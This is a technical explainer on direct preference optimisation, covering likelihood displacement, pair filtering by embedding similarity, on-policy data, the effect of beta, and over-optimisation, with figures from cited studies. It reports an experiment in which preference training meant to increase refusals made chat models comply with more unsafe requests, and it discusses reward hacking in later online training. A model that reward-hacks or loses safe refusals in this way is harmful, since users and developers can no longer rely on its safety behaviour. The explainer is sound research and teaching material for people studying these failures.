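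None of these numbers measures whether the responses that gained probability are good. The practical way to check is to sample from the model on a fixed set of prompts, before training and at each checkpoint, and sort the outputs by what matters for the task, such as whether the model refuses or answers correctly. For one-word answers, the next-token probabilities give the same information without sampling.

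### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and measure it by the average log-probability of the preferred responses across the dataset. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a more extreme version, in which the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses tend to zero.

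They showed both forms in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on just one prompt. They repeated this with ten different prompts and averaged the results:

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred token, start and lowest point | Notable tokens that gained |
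|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96, 0.27 | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | A variant of No; Yes and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.77 | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Variants of No; "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Variants of Sure; Maybe, No and Never |

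The size of a fall is a poor guide to the harm it does. The largest fall in the table, Llama's Yes from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the model still answered yes, using variants that differ only in capitals or a leading space. Gemma's No lost only 0.21, but some of that probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

Displacement also occurred in models without prior SFT, and when IPO was used instead of DPO. Long responses, large datasets and prior SFT may all make it worse, but none of them is necessary for it to occur.

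### How a preferred token can lose to its opposite

These results seem to contradict the earlier arithmetic for a single position because that arithmetic assumed training could set each logit independently. Under that assumption, a DPO step raised the preferred token's logit, lowered the rejected token's and left the others unchanged. In a real model, the logits are linked through a vector h, called the hidden embedding, which the network computes from the text so far. Each token z also has its own vector W_z, called its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). Since every logit depends on the same h, any change to h moves them all at once.

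DPO trains the model to increase log π(y_w) − log π(y_l). The softmax total is the same for both tokens and cancels, so the gradient of this difference with respect to h is W_w − W_l, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Adding this gradient to h changes the logit of every token z by ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩.

Here is an invented example with vectors of two entries, where the first entry measures how affirmative a token is. The difference between No and Never is (1, 0):

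| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Never (rejected) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" also moves it towards "Yes", because "Never" is more emphatically negative than "No". The ratio of the probability of "No" to that of "Never" rises from 8.5 to about 23, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" also becomes almost six times as likely.

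Razin and colleagues prove a general version for the case where training adjusts the hidden embeddings and unembeddings directly, in very small steps. The preferred token's log-probability changes more negatively the larger this quantity is:

⟨W_w, W_l⟩ + Σ π(z) ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩,

where the sum runs over all tokens other than the two in the pair. The first term is large when the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when tokens that the model already considers likely lie in the direction W_w − W_l. A fall is not inevitable, because training also changes the unembeddings themselves, and that raises the preferred token's logit.

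### Scoring pairs by similarity

For whole responses, it helps to go back to gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step on one pair moves the weights in the direction g_w − g_l, so the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩.

The probability of the preferred response falls if the overlap between the gradients, ⟨g_w, g_l⟩, exceeds the squared length of the preferred response's own gradient. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found a positive overlap in 71.4 per cent of test pairs from UltraFeedback, using Llama 3-8B after SFT. In those pairs, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one, though not always by enough to outweigh the increase from training on the preferred response.

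Computing two full gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper score of the same form, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same for the rejected response. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score predicts more displacement. In the exact theory, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, but these were mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass. The scores are specific to one model and need recomputing for another.

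Two identical responses score zero and have a DPO gradient of zero, so they waste computation but don't displace any probability. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found such a pair in UltraFeedback, with "Female." as both the preferred and the rejected answer. Nearly identical answers are more of a concern, as in another pair where the two answers to a reading question differed only in a few words about who had taken a coke from a cooler.

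To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then ran DPO separately on five subsets of 512 pairs, taken from around the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores. For OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the subsets fell in exactly the same order by CHES as by displacement. Preferred responses gained probability on the lowest-scoring pairs and lost a great deal on the highest-scoring ones. The researchers repeated the test with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other and which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, and with the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement, and preferred responses gained probability in almost every subset chosen with them.

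Keeping only pairs with low CHES scores could teach the model to write longer answers. In current models, the inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive (over 99 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer response has a larger embedding sum. Pairs with a longer preferred response therefore tend to get low scores, while those with a longer rejected response tend to get high ones. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version of the score when they filtered data.

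CHES also scores each pair in isolation. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one gradient step on a single pair. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, and a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole batch, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities between responses in different pairs, and the squeezing effect would add to it. A dataset in which every pair has a low score may still cause displacement, so logging is necessary even after filtering.

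### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

To see whether displacement can do real damage, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals, and used a reward model to choose between responses of the same type.

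DPO on these pairs made both models refuse less. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and the rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Since the models already refused most of the time, both responses were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the prompts. These pairs resemble No over Never because the rejected response belongs to the category that the developers want, so pushing it down moves probability out of that category. Breaking ties at random instead of using the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop.

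The researchers compared three ways of preventing this: adding an SFT loss term that rewards high probability of the preferred response; replacing the data with a "gold" set of human-labelled responses from a variety of models; and keeping only the 5 per cent of original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but filtering raised it considerably more. With the gold set, preferred responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop.

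Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs worked about as well. Refusal rates fell again when more were kept, so the method required discarding at least 85 per cent of the data. That may be acceptable for one narrow behaviour, but a general assistant needs preference data that covers many. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score highest, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. For a behaviour with clear categories, this suggests using only pairs in which one response shows the behaviour and the other does not, a simpler rule that needs no embeddings.

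The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary DPO can reverse the behaviour it is supposed to teach, but it doesn't show that this is common. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, go further and argue that preferred responses should lose probability in the standard recipe. Their argument starts from the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference model:

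average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

The average log-ratio over the reference model's responses is the forward KL divergence with a minus sign, so it must become negative as soon as the trained model differs from the reference. The penalty in RLHF instead averages over the trained model's responses. If SFT has taught the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, they resemble its own samples, and their average log-ratio should fall too. In an experiment that trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined in the run that began with SFT. Without SFT, the preferred responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero.

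How far this argument applies depends on how well SFT worked. Let p be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. Their average log-ratio is then exactly

KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π_θ).

This is negative only if DPO leaves the model further from p than SFT did. If SFT fitted the preferred responses closely, almost any change moves the model further away. If SFT fitted them loosely, or used other data, DPO could raise their probability, so a fall is more informative.

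Rafailov and colleagues also plot win rates against the average fall in log-ratio on held-out preferred responses, and find the same rise and later decline for DPO, IPO and SLiC. They conclude that falling likelihoods are "even necessary for improvement" in the standard pipeline. The plots support a weaker claim, that win rates improve for a while as likelihoods fall, because both change as the model moves away from the reference.

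The forward-KL identity also applies when both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model. On held-out prompts, the average log-ratio across preferred and rejected responses together must then fall, although the average for preferred responses alone may still rise. This may be why, in Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, preferred answers lost probability only in the runs where both answers came from the Baichuan2 family.

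The refusal experiment used pairs of this kind, so individual refusals could be expected to lose some probability. But the identity does not determine which responses gain it. A post has many good summaries, so probability lost by one can go to another. In the refusal experiment, however, much of the lost probability went to responses that complied with unsafe requests, which is unacceptable regardless of what the identity implies about average log-ratios.

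The view that a fall is expected therefore applies to runs that start with SFT on the preferred responses, on open-ended tasks with many good answers, as long as measured quality holds steady or improves. A moderate fall in these runs is no reason to intervene. The warning from Razin and colleagues matters most when outcomes divide into sharp categories, such as safe or unsafe, and both responses in many pairs belong to the same category.

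The average log-ratio of fresh samples from the reference model is a useful baseline because it estimates how much of the fall comes from general drift. If the average log-ratio of the preferred responses falls much further than this baseline, something about the pairs is lowering it.

### Better preferred responses or worse rejected ones

Making the two responses in a pair more distinct reduces displacement, and an easy way to do this is to choose a worse rejected response. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how much that helps. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of those responses. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the share of comparisons a model wins after a statistical correction for response length. The model scored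 12.7 before DPO.

| Preferred / rejected | Open Assistant 2 data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Improving the preferred response from low to best quality added 5.7 points on one dataset and 10.7 on the other. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst quality added 1.3 and 2.9. In a further test, widening the quality gap while keeping the preferred responses fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, whereas improving the preferred responses at a roughly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

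Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of rejected responses matters little, but in their results the worst rejected responses gave the best win rate on both datasets. This is consistent with very similar pairs doing some harm. They did not track the probability of the preferred responses, so their experiments can't confirm this explanation.

Their theory also leaves out displacement. According to one of their theorems, training doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. That requires training to adjust each response separately, which isn't possible in a language model because all responses depend on the same weights. In Kim and colleagues' single-pair experiment, for example, a similar response gained probability even though it wasn't in the pair.

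### Sampling pairs from the model being trained

With on-policy data, meaning pairs sampled from the model being trained, the downward pushes on rejected responses can cancel out. For any model, the average of ∇log π(y) over its own samples is zero, because probabilities must sum to 1. The pushes therefore cancel on average if the rejected responses are unselected samples from the current model and every pair has the same weight, which leaves only the upward push on the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues derive this result for small β, showing that when the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model, DPO is approximately SFT on the preferred responses plus a KL penalty.

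Their experiments support this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same preferred responses, and the two were also close on the other benchmarks. If simple imitation does nearly as well, it is unclear what the rejected responses add.

The cancellation breaks down if the rejected response is the worse of two samples, as in the refusal experiment, because it is then no longer an average sample. It also weakens as training continues on pairs that the model generated at the start. On-policy data therefore does not always prevent displacement. Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half in the refusal experiment, even though the data was on-policy.

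Small amounts of on-policy data can still help. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10 per cent on-policy rejected responses into UltraFeedback data with good preferred responses, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent and accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 80.8 to 82.2 per cent. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Using 20 per cent did not raise the win rate further. With poor preferred responses, the 10 per cent mixture raised the win rate by only 1.9 points.

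To improve the preferred responses, Kim and colleagues sampled several responses from the reference model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They ran DPO, then repeated the process with samples from the new model. The first round beat DPO on the original data in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, and the second beat it in 58.6 per cent. These gains are modest given the computation needed to generate and score new responses twice. Selecting responses with a reward model also brings back the separate proxy that DPO was meant to remove, along with the risk of ordinary reward hacking.

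*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that the best source of preference pairs depends on how far alignment has progressed. In some cases, existing pairs from other sources worked better than new samples from the model, and on-policy data helped once the model had reached what the paper calls the preference fine-tuning stage. A sensible first step is to compare the two sources on a small scale before generating a full set of samples.

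### Building and filtering pairs

Even with the responses fixed, the rule for pairing them can change the result greatly. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), with the same model, pool of responses and budget of 4,000 pairs, a rule that used one component of the score as a hard gate gave 0.311 target answers per sample, while a rule that added the components together gave 0.134. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the two rules produced pairs with nearly the same signal, and the trained models performed almost identically. A score that is good at picking the best answer may still produce poor training pairs, because DPO learns from the contrast between two answers.

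Developers can also filter pairs after building them. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trained small models to read text from images, started with five responses per input and formed all ten pairs, 237,260 in total. It removed pairs of two poor responses and tried to avoid pairs likely to cause unwanted shifts in probability. It kept responses with degenerate text as rejected examples only if they were not preferred in another pair. This avoids a contradiction that Razin and colleagues' theory also identifies as a cause of displacement.

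Some evidence favours pairing similar responses. *MCCE* (2025), which used DPO to help language models search for new molecules, found that training was stable when the two molecules in a pair had similar structures and oscillated severely without that restriction. But it judged stability by the loss curve, which can be smooth even while the probability of preferred responses falls. Molecules with similar structures also may not have similar hidden embeddings. The result is a reason to check both the probability of preferred responses and embedding similarity in specialised domains, but it is weak evidence against using distinct pairs in general.

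### Treating near-identical pairs separately

Filtering discards anything the model could have learned from similar pairs. ComPO, introduced in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tries to use them without applying the DPO loss to them. It sets aside every pair whose two responses have log-probabilities within 3 nats of each other under the reference model, and runs DPO on the rest.

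For the pairs set aside, ComPO makes well over a thousand small random changes to the weights of the model's output layer. It counts a change as a success only if the preferred responses in the batch become more likely on average and the rejected ones less likely. It combines the results into a single direction and updates only the weights with the largest entries in that direction, about 1 per cent of the layer. If too few changes succeed, it skips the update. The changes that pass this test do not cause displacement on the batch, but the test does not limit where else probability goes.

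Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 improved for all four models in the main comparison:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the close pairs | Same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71 | 9.41 | 11.66 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14 | 23.89 | 26.17 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.14 | 4.28 | 5.39 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.59 | 32.92 | 35.79 |

Removing the close pairs by itself made hardly any difference. This may be partly because a small gap in log-probability is a crude sign of similarity. "Yes" and "No" can be equally probable despite having opposite meanings, while two paraphrases of different lengths can have very different log-probabilities. Chen and colleagues accept that the gap is an imperfect criterion and suggest that CHES might separate pairs better.

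Nearly all of the gain from ComPO seems to come from the extra training step rather than from keeping the close pairs out of DPO. Applying ComPO to a Mistral model that had already been trained with DPO on all the data raised the win rate from 24.14 to 27.03. With the same ComPO settings but the close pairs left out of DPO, the win rate reached 27.14.

The direct evidence on displacement is thin. For one pair on Llama-3-8B Instruct, the preferred response's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected response's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes were in the intended direction, but tiny. On Arena-Hard, which has no correction for length, Mistral-7B Instruct's win rate dropped from 14.4 with ordinary DPO to 10.5. Its average response also shortened from 513 to 468, which may explain part of the drop. ComPO uses a modest amount of memory because it avoids backpropagation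 through the full model, but the researchers spread the many trial changes over 30 GPUs.

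## Setting the strength of the KL constraint and the stopping point

Even with better preference pairs, developers still have to choose how far to train on them, mainly by setting β and the number of updates. It is only partly right to call β the strength of the KL constraint, as most descriptions of DPO do.

### What β controls

DPO's loss never computes a KL divergence over the model's own outputs. It uses β only to turn the gap between the two log-ratios into a margin:

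| β | Gap at a margin of 2, nats | Gap at a margin of 5, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 |

The weight σ(−m) on a pair falls to about 0.007 at a margin of 5 but never reaches zero, so the margin keeps growing. If nothing else about the gradient changed, each further unit of margin would take about 2.7 times as many updates as the one before. Updates on similar pairs can also widen the margin, so real margins may grow faster than that. β therefore determines how wide the gap is when the updates become small, but it doesn't set a limit on the gap.

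There is still some truth in the usual description. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, expand the loss around the starting point. With ρ for the gap between the log-ratios, the DPO loss for small ρ is approximately

log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The middle term rewards a wider gap and the last term penalises it. If the current model writes both responses, the gradients of the average of ρ² and of RLHF's KL penalty point in the same direction. With fixed pairs, they do so only while the model is still close to the reference.

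Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the squared term then pushes down both responses in a pair. Their formula supports the slightly weaker claim that the term neither causes nor resists a fall shared by all responses. When both responses come from the reference model, the average of ρ²/2 is the variance of the log-ratio across that model's responses, and lowering all the log-ratios by the same amount doesn't change their variance.

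In a toy problem with four possible answers, they compared the gradient of the squared term with that of the true KL divergence. The two pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but agreement fell quickly as β shrank, and at small values they could point in opposing directions. The implicit constraint is therefore least reliable in the runs that drift furthest. To address this, they weight each preference pair by how much more likely the current model is than the reference to write the pair's two responses, and limit extreme weights.

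### When a smaller β trains more slowly

β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it has an effect much like lowering the learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference peaked at 0.83 nats per token with β = 0.002 and was only 0.54 with β = 0.01, as the usual view of β would predict. But at still smaller values the model barely moved.

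Kruzhilov explains this with a threshold τ, below which updates become too small to matter. Training on a pair effectively stops when βσ(−βρ) = τ, which gives

ρ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the gradient is under the threshold from the first step and training makes no progress. The gap is widest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values of β. In these runs τ was about 0.0006, so the gap was widest near β = 0.003.

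Few developers will meet this problem because most use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update and so hides much of the effect. In Kruzhilov's AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, models stayed near the reference when β was one millionth or less but learned normally at 0.001. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting at 0.1 and searching between 0.05 and 0.5, where a larger β should still keep the model closer to the reference. It also warns against confusing sums with averages of token log-probabilities. Averaging over a 200-token response divides its log-ratio by 200, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.0005.

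A more common mistake is to choose β by comparing losses. The loss depends on β and ρ only through their product, so a run with half the β needs twice the ρ to reach the same loss. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. On another dataset, the KL divergences of a similar pair of runs differed tenfold.

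Kruzhilov proposes subtracting log 2 from the loss and dividing by β, which leaves the best model unchanged and makes losses easier to compare across values of β. With the learning rate adjusted to match, the new loss produced almost the same models as the old one, so its benefit is in monitoring and tuning. Logging the raw gap in nats gives much of the same information without changing the loss. All these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on models of about 2.7 to 4 billion parameters.

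In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO worked well "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". Their later experiments, and Kruzhilov's, suggest that this does not hold in general.

### How win rates rise and fall

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained all three sizes of Pythia with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each combination of size and method. They trained each model for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, the collection of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset. The researchers also tested checkpoints from partway through each run.

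Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased for all three losses. Runs with a small β moved furthest from the reference, and most of them reached their best win rate about a quarter of the way through the data. After that, the KL kept rising while the win rate fell, so a developer who checks such a run only at the end of the epoch will miss its best model. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate had only finished warming up at update 150.

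The position of the peak is approximate, because the checkpoints were far apart and a win rate near 50 per cent on 256 prompts has a standard error of about three points. The general shape is better supported, because it appeared across many runs and again in DPO and SLiC runs that trained Gemma2-2b on Anthropic-HH.

SLiC over-optimised much as DPO did, even though its loss for a pair falls to zero once the margin reaches 1, and the pair then stops contributing to the gradient. Endlessly growing margins therefore can't be the whole cause of over-optimisation.

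#### The fitted curve

To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − b log d), where d = √KL.

R is the true reward, for which the DPO study substituted the win rate, and α and b are constants fitted to the data. If R measures the gain over the starting model, as it did for Gao and colleagues, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

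d = exp(α/b − 1).

The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/b), where d is 2.7 times its value at the peak and KL is about 7.4 times its peak value. A moderate overshoot therefore reduces the gain only slightly.

Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL fit about as well, so the evidence for measuring distance by √KL is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm. They note that their formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than choosing the best of several samples, and they advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise. The peak for one method and model is a poor guide to the peak for another.

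Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the true reward at a given KL, though they suspect this result is sensitive to other settings. If the same holds for DPO, a small β with early stopping and a larger β with a full epoch would produce similar models. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but the possibility is a reason to search over both β and the stopping point.

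#### Model size and misleading statistics

The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones at the same β, and it began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a larger language model reached its best true reward at almost the same KL as a smaller one, though a larger reward model did reduce over-optimisation. The language model's size may have mattered more in DPO because the language model also supplies the implicit reward. The largest model in the DPO study had 6.9 billion parameters, so the study's curves don't cover today's much larger models.

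Kruzhilov's point about β may help explain why the loss was a poor guide to win rates in this study, since the comparison covered runs with different values of β. It can't explain why the accuracy of the implicit reward was no better a guide, because accuracy depends only on whether the gap is positive. Under IPO, accuracy and win rate appeared weakly linked only because larger models did better on both. A lower loss usually means a better model in pretraining and SFT, so developers who judge DPO runs the same way are likely to stop too late.

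### IPO and the problem of unanimous labels

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces DPO's weak KL constraint to the Bradley–Terry formula. If a fraction p of people prefer one response to another, the formula requires a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)). The best model under DPO has a log-ratio gap equal to that difference divided by β, so the gap grows without limit as p approaches 1. If everyone prefers the first response, the best model never writes the second, however large β is.

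Preference data often look unanimous even when people disagree. With one label per pair, a response that 80 per cent of people would choose will usually win its only recorded comparison. Fitting such data exactly would require infinite rewards, in RLHF as well as in DPO. In practice, RLHF's reward model never fits infinite rewards, and developers regularise it further, so the KL penalty has a finite reward to balance, but DPO lacks this protection.

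Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a target. Its loss for one pair is proportional to

(ρ − 1/(2β))².

Below the target, the loss widens the gap. Above it, the loss narrows the gap again, which DPO's loss never does. The difference between the two is largest when preferences are nearly unanimous. For two responses compared many times, with β = 0.1, the best gaps are:

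| Share preferring the first response | DPO, nats | IPO, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern in toy problems. In one, three answers had a clear order of preference and the data contained each comparison once. After 18,000 updates, DPO put almost all the probability on the top-ranked answer at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong.

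Such long training on three comparisons comes close to the theoretical limit, unlike a single pass over a large dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who tested no language models, accept that early stopping can also curb the problem.

In the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, IPO ended at lower KL than DPO for the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, with little or none in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss functions partly explain this. The study's version of IPO has a target of 1/β for the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, which is 10 nats at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's loss still favours widening the gap at 50 nats. The original IPO target is half as large, so the same β may set different targets in different implementations.

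The target also applies only to the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the ratio of their probabilities near its reference value without keeping either probability near its own. Both probabilities can fall together, and likelihood displacement does occur under IPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) cites formal guarantees for a separate remedy, which is to replace the KL divergence.

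### How much divergence the data can support

More preference data should justify moving further from the reference, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much further. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and developers learn about them from M comparisons. With a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

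s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. While the KL budget K is below log(pM), increasing it can improve the model. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data cannot support further improvement, and moving the model further may only exploit errors in the learned reward. The budget should therefore grow roughly like log(pM).

With the 92,000 pairs of the summarisation study, the limit is about 12 nats per response if p is 1 and 7.5 if p is 0.01. Because the limit grows logarithmically with the number of pairs, doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats.

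To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy either to pick the best of up to 8,192 samples or to reweight the samples towards high rewards. The best true reward closely followed √(log M), which grows by only about 40 per cent over that range of M. For the smallest proxy, however, their tests could not distinguish this curve from log M.

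None of these experiments trained a language model with DPO, and their limit of 7.5 to 12 nats doesn't apply to it. Kruzhilov's 0.83 nats per token would come to 83 nats for a 100-token answer. That is far above the limit but doesn't prove over-optimisation, because picking the best of many samples achieves the same improvement with far less KL than gradient training. DPO has no setting for K, so the theory can't be used to choose β either. It does suggest that doubling a large dataset should move the best stopping point only slightly.

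### Conservative DPO before online training

Some developers follow DPO with online reinforcement learning against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a large β in the DPO stage is then the less safe choice, even though the second stage starts close to the reference.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each of the three models online on grade-school mathematics problems, using scores from three small reward models. To measure hacking, they rescaled the reward models' score and accuracy, subtracted accuracy from the score, and added up the positive differences. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so hacking rose with β.

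The design can't support that conclusion. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The online stage also had its own penalty for moving away from the DPO model, which was stronger at higher β, so the three runs differed in both stages. The lowest β was three times the common default of 0.1, so the experiment didn't test the values most developers use.

The measure is also doubtful because it adds up only the stretches where the difference was positive. The difference was negative for most of training, and it reached about minus three million in the run with the lowest β.

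Sahoo and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the model's outputs after DPO with a large β. But the three models had almost the same entropy before online training (0.81 to 0.82), and the one trained with the largest β gained a little during it. Their own proof also shows that entropy rises with β, whereas their explanation requires it to fall.

The question is still worth testing, because a constraint that helps in one stage might hurt in the next. A convincing test would hold the online penalty fixed, repeat each run and include smaller values of β. Until then, developers have no good reason to lower β in DPO for the sake of later online training, or to assume that a high β will protect that training.

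### Choosing β and a checkpoint

A reasonable search starts with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 while the data, optimiser and learning rate stay fixed. Changing the learning rate alters how far the model moves at each β, so it calls for a new sweep. Eight checkpoints per epoch are enough for a first look if several fall in the first quarter.

The KL divergence should be measured at each checkpoint, on the model's own outputs. The estimate is the average of log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, sampled at temperature 1 without truncating the distribution. The log-ratios of the preferred responses in the dataset can't replace this average, because those responses don't come from the trained model. The result should be recorded per token as well as per response, since longer answers tend to raise the total.

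The next step is to score the same outputs with a measure that isn't part of the training loss, such as human comparisons, a judge model with a correction for length, or a benchmark with known answers. Plotting that score against √KL for all runs on one graph shows where quality peaks and whether any value of β scores higher than the others at the same KL.

On some tasks, the log-ratio of the preferred responses can serve as an early filter that takes little compute. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length on an agent that handles customer-service tasks. Checking whether this log-ratio stayed positive was a better way to choose a checkpoint than using the margin or accuracy. One overfitted model's score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The preferred responses on these tasks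 were correct, so making them less likely hurt performance. In summarisation, where many answers are good, the same filter would have rejected checkpoints whose win rates were still improving.

Noise can easily determine which candidate scores highest. Four values of β with eight checkpoints each give 32 candidates. If all were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of three points, the top scorer would appear about six points better than it was. Scoring every candidate on the same prompts and using more prompts both reduce this problem. It also helps to retest the leading few on fresh prompts and, if they remain tied, to choose the one with the lowest KL.

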